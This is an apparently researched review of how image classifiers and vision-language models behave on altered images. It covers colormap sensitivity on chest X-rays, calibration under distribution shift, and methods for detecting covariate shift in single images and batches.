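X-rays and many microscope images store one brightness value per pixel, and software often displays them in colour using a lookup table called a colormap. Vohra, Jiang and Xu (2026), in *Mutual Colormap Dependence*, tested whether the choice of colormap changes a model's answers. They showed 64 chest X-rays in grey and in five coloured versions to GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-VL-235B, and asked whether a finding, such as a partly collapsed lung, was present. Brighter tissue stayed brighter in every version, and the prompt told the models to ignore the colours.

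These models pick their answers partly at random, so some answers change even when the image does not. The study therefore asked each question three times per colormap and measured

MCD = H(p̄) − (1/6) Σ_k H(p_k).

H is entropy (a measure of how varied the answers are), p_k is the distribution of answers under colormap k, and p̄ is the average of the six distributions. MCD is zero only if all six colormaps give the same distribution.

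All four models changed some of their answers when the X-rays were coloured. Vohra and colleagues found that at least one coloured version overturned Claude's majority answer on 29 of the 64 X-rays, compared with about 4 when they only resampled its answers to the grey image. For GPT the figures were 16 and about 5. Gemini's 14 changes were within the range expected from resampling. Qwen's accuracy fell from 54% in grey to between 32% and 41% in colour, mostly because it declined to answer more often.

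Claude's accuracy changed little, at 56% in grey and 49% to 58% in colour, so measuring only accuracy would have missed most of its changed answers. Guessing would score about 50%, because half of the X-rays for each finding were positive cases. Claude may have had little evidence for its answers, which would make them easy to change. On 50 easier questions about medical scans, GPT's accuracy fell from 86% in grey to 76% with one colormap, and Qwen's fell from 78% to 60% with another.

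The repeated grey images were an important control because GPT and Qwen, when asked to count cell nuclei, gave mostly different numbers for six showings of the same grey picture, and recolouring added no detectable disagreement. The study had no similar control for other harmless changes, such as shifting or resizing the image by one pixel. Some of the instability on the X-rays may therefore come from the general sensitivity to small input changes that Lin and colleagues measured, rather than from colour in particular.

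## Confidence and calibration on altered images

A classifier that loses accuracy on altered images does less harm if its confidence falls too, because a user can then accept the confident labels and send the rest to a person. This works only if confidence still tracks accuracy on images unlike the training photographs, and in most tests it does so only partly.

### Measuring the gap between confidence and accuracy

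The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The experimenter sorts predictions into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct labels. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the size of the bins:

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / N) · |acc_m − conf_m|,

where n_m of the N predictions fall into bin m. For example, a network might label 100 photographs as follows.

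| Bin | Photographs | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 50 | 95% | 84% | 11 points |
| Medium confidence | 30 | 75% | 70% | 5 points |
| Low confidence | 20 | 45% | 50% | 5 points |

The ECE is 0.5 × 11 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 5 = 8 points.

Overconfidence is mean confidence minus accuracy, which here is 79% − 73% = 6 points. It is smaller than the ECE because the network is underconfident in the lowest bin, and gaps of opposite sign cancel. If a network is overconfident in every bin, the two measures are equal.

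A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help identify its errors. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues point out in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) that a model can reach a perfect score by giving the same probabilities for every input. If the example network gave all 100 photographs a confidence of 73%, its ECE would be zero, but nobody could tell from the confidence which labels to check. Researchers therefore also report the error-detection AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 1 if every correct prediction has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 if confidence is no better than chance at telling them apart.

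Calibration on altered images depends on how far confidence falls when accuracy falls. Suppose an alteration costs a network 20 points of accuracy.

| Case | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 80% | 82% | 2 points |
| Confidence falls equally | 60% | 62% | 2 points |
| Confidence falls less | 60% | 75% | 15 points |
| Confidence falls more | 60% | 50% | −10 points |

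If a classifier's confidence falls as much as its accuracy on altered images, users can interpret the confidence scores as before. If confidence falls less than accuracy, more wrong labels pass any fixed confidence threshold. If it falls more, people have to check many correct labels.

### Why one temperature may not suit all images

Temperature scaling is the standard correction for a trained network. It divides all the scores by a constant T before the softmax:

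p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

Dividing scores of 5, 3 and 1 by T before the softmax gives a confidence of 86.7% at T = 1, 66.5% at T = 2 and 98.2% at T = 0.5. The predicted label stays the same because dividing by a positive constant keeps the scores in order. The user chooses T by finding the value that makes the correct labels most probable on labelled photographs that the network did not train on.

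A temperature T fitted on clean photographs corrects the average miscalibration on those photographs. If a network is 10 points overconfident on clean images and 30 points overconfident on degraded ones, the fitted T will be too small for the degraded ones. A network that is underconfident on clean images gets a T below 1, which also raises its confidence on degraded images, where its confidence may already be too high.

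In *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained DenseNet-121 on three datasets of small images and tested it on corrupted versions, averaging over 15 corruptions at five severities. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE from 23.5 to 17.2 points on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and from 41.2 to 13.3 on CIFAR-100, but raised it from 25.8 to 36.2 on Tiny ImageNet. The network classified only 24% of the corrupted Tiny ImageNet images correctly, so the fitted temperature had probably sharpened probabilities that were already too high.

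Good calibration on clean images is not a dependable sign of robustness. In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) found that it predicted accuracy loss under corruption better in some settings than in others.

### From the 2019 benchmark to the 2025 study

Ovadia and colleagues found that calibration on clean images does not carry over to degraded ones. They trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, then tested them on 16 kinds of distortion at five strengths each. As the distortions got stronger, accuracy fell and expected calibration error (ECE) rose. Temperature scaling gave a low ECE under mild distortion. Its ECE rose significantly as distortion increased but stayed below that of the uncorrected networks.

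Ensembles did best under strong distortion. An ensemble averages the probabilities of several networks trained separately from different random starting weights. When the networks disagree about an image, the average spreads over several labels and confidence falls. Ovadia and colleagues used ten networks and found that five gave most of the benefit. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not improve its accuracy or calibration under medium and strong distortion, so the ensemble's gain did not come simply from having more parameters.

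Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, tested a wider set of methods on natural changes, such as animal photographs from camera traps in new places, mammograms from different scanners and tissue slides with different staining. They trained 420 models for eight tasks. Some started from random weights, and others were fine-tuned from foundation models such as CLIP and DINOv2, which are large networks pretrained for general use.

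They compared ordinary training with losses that discourage extreme confidence. Label smoothing lowers the target for the correct class from 100%, here to about 95%, and shares the remainder among the classes. Entropy regularisation penalises outputs concentrated on a single label. The focal loss gives less weight to examples that the network already labels correctly with high probability. Without correction after training, label smoothing and entropy regularisation together gave the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks, and on two of them it was half that of ordinary training. With correction, no loss was consistently better than the ordinary one.

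The most effective correction for single models was to fit the temperature on a mixture of normal validation images and unrelated pictures of textures. Each texture picture gets the same target probability for every class, since none of the labels applies. Adding texture pictures equal to about 10% of the validation set worked well on most tasks, even for medical scans, which look nothing like textures. The method probably works because the texture pictures raise the fitted temperature, which lowers confidence on all images. This would also explain why it often made calibration worse on unshifted images.

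Simple temperature scaling with texture pictures did at least as well as a newer method designed for shifted data. Fine-tuned foundation models were better calibrated than models trained from scratch, whichever correction Roschewitz and colleagues applied. After an additional test, they attributed this to the pretraining and not to the size of the models. Ensembles of three models improved calibration further, and worked best when a temperature was fitted for each member before averaging, without the texture pictures. Averaging already lowers confidence, so lowering it further with texture pictures may have been too much.

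These results apply better to natural shifts than to changes in image quality, because none of the eight tasks isolates pixelation, missing colour or a changed input size.

### Visible damage and unfamiliar subtypes

Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, compared visible damage with a change that leaves the pictures looking normal. They trained ResNet-50 from scratch to name broad categories, using only some of the subtypes in each, then tested it on the others. For example, a network might train on some kinds of big cat and then have to label a different kind as "big cat". Across four datasets, accuracy was 13 to 39 points lower on the unfamiliar subtypes, but confidence fell much less.

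To make a fair comparison, they applied the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions to photographs of the familiar subtypes. For each corruption, they interpolated between the five severities to find the strength that reduced accuracy as much as the unfamiliar subtypes did. They left out corruptions that could not reduce accuracy that much and averaged the results for the rest.

| Dataset | Confidence lost, visible corruption | Confidence lost, unfamiliar subtypes |
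|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 25 categories | 18.6 points | 10.8 points |
| Living things, 17 categories | 19.0 points | 8.9 points |
| Man-made objects, 26 categories | 23.1 points | 16.2 points |
| iNaturalist, 25 biological orders | 8.3 points | 3.8 points |
| Average | 17.3 points | 9.9 points |

Accuracy fell by about 28 points on average. Confidence fell by about 60% as much as accuracy under visible corruption, and by about 35% as much on unfamiliar subtypes. Visible corruption still added about 11 points of overconfidence.

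Much of the difference between the two shifts disappeared with a network pretrained on ImageNet. On the 25 ImageNet categories, its ratio of lost confidence to lost accuracy was 0.56 for corruption and 0.52 for unfamiliar subtypes, compared with 0.76 and 0.37 for the network trained from scratch. (The main comparison implies about 0.61 instead of 0.76, so the two analyses probably used different calculations.) The pretrained figures are more relevant to someone who downloads a classifier, and they suggest that its confidence falls only a little more than half as much as its accuracy, whether or not the change is visible.

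Pixelation is one of the 15 corruptions tested, so classifiers would probably become less confident on pixelated images, but not by enough to match their drop in accuracy. This prediction is weak because it relies on an average that includes noise, fog and other corruptions, which may affect confidence differently. The corruption test also used only ResNet-50, and only three corruptions could match the small accuracy loss on iNaturalist.

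Su and colleagues also found that the best temperature depended on the subtype: 1.2 to 1.7 for familiar subtypes and 2 to 3 for unfamiliar ones. Using the higher value cut the ECE on unfamiliar subtypes to between 2 and 5 points but raised it to about 10 on familiar ones. The same problem would arise in a system that receives both clean and degraded photographs, unless it can tell them apart.

### Confidence on pixelated photographs

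The most direct evidence on pixelation comes from *Problem-dependent attention and effort in neural networks*, in which Rohlfs (2022) tested 12 pretrained ImageNet classifiers on photographs shrunk and then restored to the usual size. The table gives the accuracy of three of the classifiers by the length of the shrunken photograph's shorter side.

| Network | 256 pixels (usual) | 128 pixels | 64 pixels | 32 pixels | 16 pixels |
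|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 77.4% | 70.6% | 51.0% | 21.9% | 4.4% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 73.9% | 64.6% | 48.8% | 24.7% | 6.6% |
| AlexNet | 56.6% | 44.8% | 25.9% | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The best classifiers were more than 90% confident on 50% to 60% of the full-size photographs. This share shrank with each step of pixelation, but too slowly, so the networks tended to be overconfident on the smaller images. Inception v3 was especially overconfident, while EfficientNet-B0 and GoogLeNet may have been slightly underconfident. Rohlfs charts these results but does not calculate the expected calibration error.

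Confidence also became a weaker guide to whether the classifier was right about an individual photograph. Its correlation with correctness was around 0.4 to 0.6 at full size and 0.1 to 0.3 at 16 pixels. Some of this decline follows from the lower accuracy alone, because a correlation with a yes-or-no outcome shrinks when one outcome becomes rare. If confidence still separated right from wrong answers equally well, a fall in accuracy from 77% to 5% would reduce a correlation of 0.50 to about 0.29. But Rohlfs found that, at the strongest pixelation, high-confidence predictions were hardly more likely to be correct than low-confidence ones, so confidence also became worse at separating right from wrong answers.

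Confidence at 64 pixels was still reliable enough to help decide whether a larger version of the image was needed. Rohlfs built a system that classified the 64-pixel version first and moved on to 128 and then 256 pixels only when confidence fell below a threshold. With the best classifier, this reduced the data read from ImageNet photographs by 40.6% while keeping at least 95% of the original accuracy. Rohlfs left out the 32- and 16-pixel versions because confidence at those sizes was too unreliable.

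### Stated and internal confidence in vision-language models

Vision-language models that answer in words offer two kinds of confidence. Stated confidence is the number from 0 to 100 that a model gives when a user asks how confident it is. Internal confidence is the average probability of the tokens (words or parts of words) in the answer, which a user can calculate with an open model.

Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, compared the two on 100 food photographs, each with four possible labels, under six kinds of degradation at three strengths. The table shows the results for Qwen2-VL-2B, a model with about two billion parameters, on photographs that were downsampled and then restored to their original size. The photographs are at most 512 pixels on the longer side, so shrinking them to 15% leaves at most 77 pixels on that side.

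| Photographs | Accuracy | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, internal confidence | ECE of stated confidence | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99% | 0.49 | 0.92 | 9.0 points | 0.2 points |
| Shrunk to 50% and restored | 99% | 0.50 | 0.93 | 9.0 points | 0.2 points |
| Shrunk to 30% and restored | 95% | 0.60 | 0.97 | 6.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Shrunk to 15% and restored | 92% | 0.50 | 0.95 | 3.6 points | 6.9 points |

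The average stated confidence was between 87% and 90% under every condition, whether or not the answers were correct. The internal confidence separated right from wrong answers far better. The first two rows are weak evidence for this, because each has only one wrong answer in 100 photographs. The last row has eight wrong answers, and its 95% confidence intervals do not overlap (0.30 to 0.70 for stated confidence and 0.88 to 1.00 for internal).

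The last two columns show that a temperature fitted on the original photographs can worsen calibration on altered ones. The model was underconfident on the originals, so Ferdous fitted a temperature of 0.5, which squares the odds. A confidence of 90%, or 9 to 1, becomes 81 to 1, or 98.8%. That is almost exactly right when accuracy is 99%, but about 7 points too high when accuracy is 92%.

The second model, SmolVLM, gave a usable number in only 1 of 15 attempts to get it to state its confidence. Its internal confidence fell from 93.5% on the original photographs to 90.1% on those shrunk to 15%, while its accuracy fell from 97% to 92%, so it was still slightly underconfident on average. However, its confidence became a poorer guide to which answers were wrong, with the AUROC falling from 0.77 to 0.62.

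In very dark photographs, Qwen2-VL's accuracy dropped from 99% to 22%, but its stated confidence fell by only 3 points and its internal confidence by 6. The 22% figure is uncertain because Ferdous (2026), in *Bigger or Cheaper?*, reports 60% for the same model at the same darkness setting. Differences in prompts or in how short answers were scored may explain the gap.

That follow-up tested whether a larger model closes the gap between stated and internal confidence. It also tested 4-bit quantization, which rounds a model's weights to save memory. The figures are averages over the original photographs and the 18 degraded conditions.

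| Model | Accuracy | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, internal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters, full precision | 90.4% | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| 2 billion parameters, 4-bit | 88.8% | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| 7 billion parameters, 4-bit | 93.5% | 0.69 | 0.98 |

Ferdous concludes that model size improves internal confidence much more than stated confidence. The AUROC of internal confidence is 0.80 for the small 4-bit model and 0.98 for the larger one. But the small model reached 0.95 at full precision, so most of the larger model's gain made up for damage caused by rounding. The study did not include a full-precision version of the larger model, which could have separated the effects of size and rounding.

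The small full-precision model is another example of ECE being misleading. Its stated confidence was almost useless for finding errors, yet had an ECE of only 1.1 points, better than the 5.3 points of its internal confidence.

In practice, a system needs one threshold for all its images. Ferdous set a threshold on internal confidence so that each model answered 90% of the original photographs, then applied it unchanged to the degraded ones. (Average thresholded confidence, a method of estimating accuracy without labels, also carries over a threshold.) On photographs with the strongest glare, the small 4-bit model still answered 65% and got 18% of those wrong. The 7-billion-parameter model answered only 39% of the darkest photographs and got all of them right. Its accuracy on the full set of dark photographs was 80%, so its confidence had fallen more than its accuracy warranted. With only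 39 answers, though, its true error rate on the photographs it answered could plausibly be several percent.

### Grayscale and input size

None of these studies measured calibration on grayscale images or at a changed input size, and there seem to be no published figures for either. The closest evidence on colour comes from microscope slides of lymph node tissue, whose colours vary because hospitals stain them differently. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a small vision transformer on these slides. Its accuracy fell from 92.3% on validation slides to 82.4% on slides from another hospital, and its ECE rose from 6.7 to 16.3 points. If overconfidence caused all of the ECE, mean confidence fell by less than half a point while accuracy fell by 9.9 points.

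The same kind of transformer, fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, lost 16.8 points of accuracy on corrupted images, and its ECE rose by 6.5 points. By the same reasoning, its confidence fell by about 10 points, much more than it did at the new hospital. Grayscale conversion keeps the picture sharp, so it is more like a change of stain than like corruption, and confidence might fall much less than accuracy. This is a guess from a two-class medical task in which the hospitals' images differed in more than colour. ImageNet classifiers have also seen some grey photographs in training, which could help.

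For input size, even the direction of the effect on confidence is unclear, because the changed channel averages that ResNet-50 produces on small inputs could raise or lower it. Labelling 500 altered photographs is enough to estimate a particular classifier's overconfidence to within about 4 percentage points.

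## Detecting that the inputs have changed

A classifier's confidence often falls too little on degraded images to reveal the problem, so some systems check the images themselves. An archive that mostly receives colour photographs may want to flag the occasional grey scan, so it needs to check each image separately. A security camera operator may instead want to know whether this week's pictures as a whole differ from the training photographs, perhaps because the lens has fogged up. Testing a batch can detect changes too slight to notice in a single image, because it combines evidence from many images. But it works poorly when only a few images are altered, and it usually does not identify which ones.

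### Scores for a single image

A single-image detector computes a score and flags the image if the score is too unusual. The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, which is just the classifier's confidence:

s(x) = max_i p_i.

The energy score uses the raw class scores before the softmax:

s(x) = log Σ_i exp(z_i).

It is high when at least one class score is high, and low when all of them are low. The Mahalanobis distance uses the activations f of a late layer instead of the class scores:

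d(x) = min_c (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c),

where μ_c is the average of f over the training images of class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the activations normally vary within a class. A deviation of 0.5 in one activation adds 0.25 to the distance if that activation has a standard deviation of 1, but 25 if its standard deviation is 0.1 (assuming that the activations vary independently).

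A detector's threshold is usually set so that 95% of normal validation images pass. *CAMEO* (Attia and Mukherjee, 2026) sets one this way for photographs of skin lesions, scoring each new image by how well the main patterns in the training features can reconstruct its features. False alarms can then easily outnumber real ones. If 100 of 10,000 photographs are grey and the detector catches them all, it also flags about 495 normal ones, so about five out of six alarms are false.

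### Should a detector reject a grey dog?

Researchers mostly developed these scores to find objects of unknown classes, and the scores can disagree about a grayscale photograph of a dog. Suppose a network gives a colour photograph class scores of 5 for golden retriever, 3 for Labrador and 1 for cat. Converting it to grayscale removes the coat colour, and the Labrador score rises to 5. The maximum softmax probability falls from 86.7% to 49.5%, so a detector that uses it may reject the picture. The energy score rises from 5.14 to 5.70, so an energy detector would rate the grayscale picture as more normal than the original. The effect on the Mahalanobis distance depends on whether removing colour changes activations that rarely vary in training.

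The right outcome depends on the detector's purpose.

| Purpose | Grey dog, correct label | Grey dog, wrong label | Colour photograph of an unknown class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find new classes | Pass | Pass | Flag |
| Catch wrong labels | Pass | Flag | Flag |
| Notice altered images | Flag | Flag | Pass |

*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) argues that a good model should generalise to altered images and reject only unknown classes. Its tests therefore include altered images of known classes, which a detector should accept. The best detectors of the time did much worse on this test because they relied too heavily on appearance. The benchmark *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) uses the same rule, so a detector should accept a blurry image of a dog if dogs are a known class. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey, describes a minority view that a system should reject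 altered images because they usually cause a large drop in accuracy.

The disagreement is partly about the size of that drop, which varies with the classifier. CLIP correctly labelled 92% of the grey photographs in Burgert and colleagues' 16-category test, so rejecting them all would mostly throw away correct answers. Singh and colleagues' pretrained bird classifier mislabelled 69% of grey photographs, so rejecting them would mostly prevent errors.

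*ImageNet-OOD* tested whether detectors respond more to new classes or to changes in how images look. Its 31,807 photographs show 637 classes outside ImageNet's usual 1,000, but they come from the same larger collection and look much the same. Newer detectors responded more strongly to artistic renderings of known classes than to these unknown classes, even when both were about equally far from the training images. In one example, zooming in on an ostrich left the predicted label unchanged but lowered the picture's ranking by 38.4% on one detector's score and 39.6% on another's. The newer detectors were hardly better at finding the new classes than the maximum softmax probability, which is the classifier's confidence in its top label. Earlier studies had found that they were no better at catching wrong labels either, so this confidence is a reasonable first choice for catching errors.

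Training can also determine how a network treats grey images. *CSI* (2020) trained networks on one class of small images at a time and tested whether they could recognise the other classes as new. Standard training teaches a network to treat a grey copy as equivalent to the original, and the study compared this with training that teaches it to represent the two differently. Both gave an AUROC of 0.88, but the first network would probably treat a grey photograph of a familiar object as familiar, and the second would probably treat it as new.

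### How well the scores detect altered images

*From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues, 2026) tests existing detectors on altered ImageNet images, using a vision transformer. AUROC measures how well a detector's score separates altered images from normal ones.

| Altered images | Maximum softmax | Energy | Mahalanobis |
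|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 (new photographs, collected the same way) | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| ImageNet-C (synthetic corruptions) | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, sketches and other renderings) | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

An AUROC of 0.75 is too low for reliable detection. When the threshold was set to pass 95% of normal photographs, 71% to 88% of corrupted ones also passed, depending on the detection score used. These figures are not specific to pixelation.

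*Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) gives separate results for blur, the corruption closest to an enlarged thumbnail. Its generative model, which learns what normal images look like, had an AUROC of 0.74 on the mildest defocus blur and 0.80 on the strongest. At the strongest blur, a threshold set to accept 95% of normal images still accepted about half of the blurred ones.

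Gabetni and colleagues suggest that the last layers of a classifier lose much of the evidence that an image was altered, because training makes them focus on the object's class. In their vision transformer, the middle layers separated altered from normal images best. They used these layers for a detector that starts with known normal images and an unlabelled mixture of normal and altered ones. It repeatedly labels the images closest to either group, then trains a small classifier on the labelled images. Its average AUROC was 0.98 when half of the mixture was altered and 0.92 when only 5% was.

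However, the method learns to recognise a particular alteration. When trained on ImageNet-C, it reached an AUROC of only 0.57 to 0.71 on other kinds of altered images. It would suit an operator who already has many images from the new conditions, but not one who needs to detect unknown faults.

### Monitoring a car's camera

Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, built a monitor that checks one image at a time and needs no access to the driving software. A separate foundation model turns each camera image into a list of features. A second model, fitted to the features of normal street images, estimates how common those features are, and the monitor flags images whose features are rare. A normalising flow usually worked best as the second model. It is a network that learns a reversible mapping from the features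 to a standard bell curve, which lets it calculate their density.

The table compares some of these monitors with two scores computed inside a network that labels every pixel of a street scene. "Missed" is the share of altered pictures accepted as normal when the threshold is set to accept 95% of normal pictures.

| Detector | Dense synthetic fog, AUROC | Missed | Synthetic rain, AUROC | Missed |
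|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 0.49 | 99% | 0.50 | 99% |
| GradNorm (size of the network's gradients) | 0.98 | 6% | 0.99 | 0% |
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with flow | 0.93 | 25% | 0.97 | 12% |
| CLIP ResNet-50, with flow | 0.86 | 53% | 0.95 | 16% |
| Grounding DINO, with flow | 1.00 | 0% | 1.00 | 2% |

The energy score was useless here, although it had reached 0.74 on ImageNet-C with a different network. Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects from text descriptions, did best, but it missed 36% of pictures with light fog and 35% of those taken in real rain. The ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 beat CLIP's ResNet-50 on both tests, so foundation models were not always better than ordinary ones at detecting changes in appearance. The large DINOv2 models missed at least 54% of the densely foggy pictures. This may be because their features hardly change in bad weather, which helps a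 classifier but leaves a monitor with little to detect.

Keser and colleagues also tested whether the monitor picks out pictures that cause errors. They took street-labelling networks trained on Cityscapes, the collection of normal street photographs, and ran them on pictures from India. One network, built on ResNet-50, scored 43.6% on all the pictures, measured by the overlap between predicted and true regions. It scored 46.9% on the half that the monitor rated most normal and 49.4% on the top quarter. Accuracy therefore rose with the monitor's rating, but gaining 5.8 points required discarding three quarters of the pictures. None of these tests used grayscale or low-resolution images.

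### Testing a whole batch

A two-sample test compares new images with a reference set of normal ones that the network did not train on. It estimates how often a difference at least as large as the observed one would arise if both groups came from the same source.

1. **Reduce each image to a few numbers.** Comparing raw pixels works poorly with small samples, so the test uses features from a network, or the classifier's softmax probabilities.
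2. **Compute a statistic that measures the difference between the groups.** A common choice is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For m reference images x and n new images x′, it is estimated by

   MMD² = 1/(m² − m) · Σ_{i≠j} k(x_i, x_j) + 1/(n² − n) · Σ_{i≠j} k(x′_i, x′_j) − 2/(mn) · Σ_{i,j} k(x_i, x′_j).

The function k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/σ) measures the similarity of two images, from 1 for identical images to nearly 0 for very different ones. MMD² adds the average similarities within the two groups of images and subtracts twice the average similarity between the groups. To set the significance threshold, a permutation test pools all the images and repeatedly splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, recomputing MMD² each time. The difference is significant at the 5% level if at most 5% of the splits give a value at least as large as the original.

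As a small example, suppose a program rates the sharpness of each image from 0 to 9. Four reference photographs get 9, 8, 7 and 6, and four new ones get 3, 2, 1 and 0. The median distance between all pairs is 4, which is a usual choice for σ. Two images that differ by 1 then have a similarity of exp(−1/4) = 0.78, and two that differ by 3 have 0.11. The average similarity is 0.530 within each group and 0.009 between the groups, so

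MMD² = 0.530 + 0.530 − 2 × 0.009 = 1.04.

There are 70 ways to split eight images into two groups of four. Only the original split and the same split with the group names swapped give 1.04. The next highest value is 0.35. The p-value is therefore 2/70 = 2.9%, and the test detects a change. With three images in each group there are only 20 splits, so the p-value could never fall below 10%, however blurred the new photographs were.

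A simpler alternative to MMD is to test each number separately with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the two groups' cumulative distributions. Running many tests produces more false alarms, so the Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. A classifier with ten classes needs ten tests, so each one counts as detecting a change only if its p-value is 0.5% or less.

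### How many images a test needs

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared many such tests on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. The most successful method ran Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the classifier's softmax probabilities, so anyone with a trained classifier already has most of what the test needs. The table shows how often this method detected a change at the 5% significance level. The geometric changes combined rotating, shifting and zooming in.

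| Change | 10 images | 50 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all simulated changes | 19% | 47% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Large geometric change | 30% | 70% | 70% | 97% | 100% |
| Small geometric change | 0% | 23% | 30% | 70% | 93% |
| Weak noise | 0% | 3% | 3% | 10% | 10% |

These rates include batches in which only some images were altered. When only 10% of the images were altered, the test detected the change 25% of the time with 100 images and 54% of the time with 1,000. Rabanser and colleagues suggest looking for individual outliers in such cases.

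*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) introduced the Detectron, which needs fewer images and looks specifically for changes that may harm the classifier. It trains new copies of the classifier to keep giving the right answers on the training data but to disagree with the original classifier on the new images. Disagreeing is easy if the new images are unlike anything in training, but if the training data determine how to label the new images, it is hard for the copies to disagree without making errors on the training data.

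The training loss enforces this priority by giving each new image a weight of 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of new images. With 50 new images, disagreeing on all of them counts for 50/51, slightly less than getting one more training image right. The Detectron repeats the procedure on up to 100 samples of normal images to measure how much disagreement occurs without any change, and raises an alarm if disagreement on the new batch exceeds the 95th percentile of those results. A second version compares the entropy of the copies' averaged predictions instead of counting disagreements.

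The table gives detection rates at the 5% level. CIFAR-10.1 consists of new photographs chosen to resemble CIFAR-10, and the tissue slides come from hospitals that were not in the training data.

| Test | CIFAR-10.1, 10 images | 20 | 50 | Tissue slides, 10 images | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax test from Rabanser and colleagues' study | 7% | 5% | 12% | 16% | 38% | 87% |
| Entropy of an ordinary ensemble | 33% | 52% | 68% | 14% | 26% | 82% |
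| Detectron, entropy version | 35% | 56% | 92% | 97% | 100% | 100% |

The Detectron has a clear advantage on the tissue slides, where ten images were nearly always enough to detect the shift. On CIFAR-10.1, it was no better than an ordinary ensemble when given 10 or 20 images, within a margin of error of about five points, and pulled ahead only with 50. It also needs more computation because it trains several networks for each test, although a few training steps per network are often enough. In *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold*, Saragih, Cao and Balaji (2025) detect harmful shifts using a model that generates network weights, and report better results than the closest comparable method.

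Ginsberg and colleagues did not test grayscale or low-resolution images. The Detectron would probably raise an alarm for a grey batch even if the classifier handled it well. Few ImageNet photographs are grey, so the training data did little to make the Detectron's networks agree with the classifier on grey images. If the classifier and those networks had all been trained with random grayscale copies, it would be much harder to make them disagree.

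### Checking the pixels directly

A user who is worried about a particular alteration can often measure it without a neural network. For example, a grayscale image has equal colour channels, so the average difference between each pixel's largest and smallest channel is zero, apart from small rounding errors introduced by some file formats. This check needs only one image, far fewer than a statistical test on features. It misses sepia prints, whose channels differ, but a program can also check whether pixels of equal brightness have nearly the same colour, as they do in a sepia print.

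About 1.8% of the ImageNet validation photographs are grayscale, so some grey images are normal. A batch of 50 from the same source would have about a 0.2% chance of containing five or more, so finding five would be good evidence that the inputs have changed.

A 64-pixel thumbnail can hold detail only up to 32 cycles in each direction. Smoothly enlarging it to 224 pixels raises the limit to 112 cycles but adds almost no detail, so about 92% of the enlarged image's frequency range, 1 − (32/112)², is nearly empty. A program can detect this by calculating the spectrum with a Fourier transform and comparing the energy above 32 cycles with the usual amount in training photographs.

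This check is less certain than the one for colour. An out-of-focus photograph or a picture of a clear sky also has little fine detail. Nearest-neighbour enlargement produces blocks with sharp edges, which contain high frequencies, and noise added after enlargement can also fill the empty frequency range. A program can find the blocks by looking for repeated pixels, but noise is harder to deal with.

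The check should also use the image that the network will receive. If someone enlarges a 500-pixel photograph to 1,000 pixels, the file looks blurry at full size, but shrinking it to 224 pixels removes the empty high-frequency range, and the network loses almost nothing. A program can detect a smaller input size from the array's dimensions and a padded canvas from its border of constant values. No simple pixel statistic measures the apparent size of the object, because a program would first have to find the object.

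### Resizing artefacts in older benchmarks

Such simple statistics have also exposed a fault in the benchmarks for detecting unknown classes. Many studies trained a network on CIFAR-10 and tested whether it could recognise pictures from two other collections, LSUN (scenes) and ImageNet, as unfamiliar. The versions of these pictures in common use had been shrunk with faulty software, which left visible noise. *CSI* tested whether this noise alone gave the pictures away, using the total variation of an image:

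TV(x) = Σ (x_i − x_j)²,

where the sum runs over all pairs of neighbouring pixels. An edge that jumps from 50 to 200 in one step contributes 150² = 22,500. If blur spreads it over three steps of 50, the contribution falls to 7,500. The score was the absolute difference between an image's total variation and the training average, so it could flag images that were too noisy or too smooth.

| Detector trained on CIFAR-10 | LSUN, faulty → corrected | ImageNet, faulty → corrected |
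|---|---|---|
| Total variation only | 0.96 → 0.44 | 0.91 → 0.53 |
| Network trained to recognise rotations | 0.89 → 0.78 | 0.91 → 0.83 |
| CSI's own method, without labels | 0.98 → 0.90 | 0.98 → 0.93 |
| Maximum softmax of an ordinary classifier | 0.91 → 0.88 | 0.88 → 0.87 |

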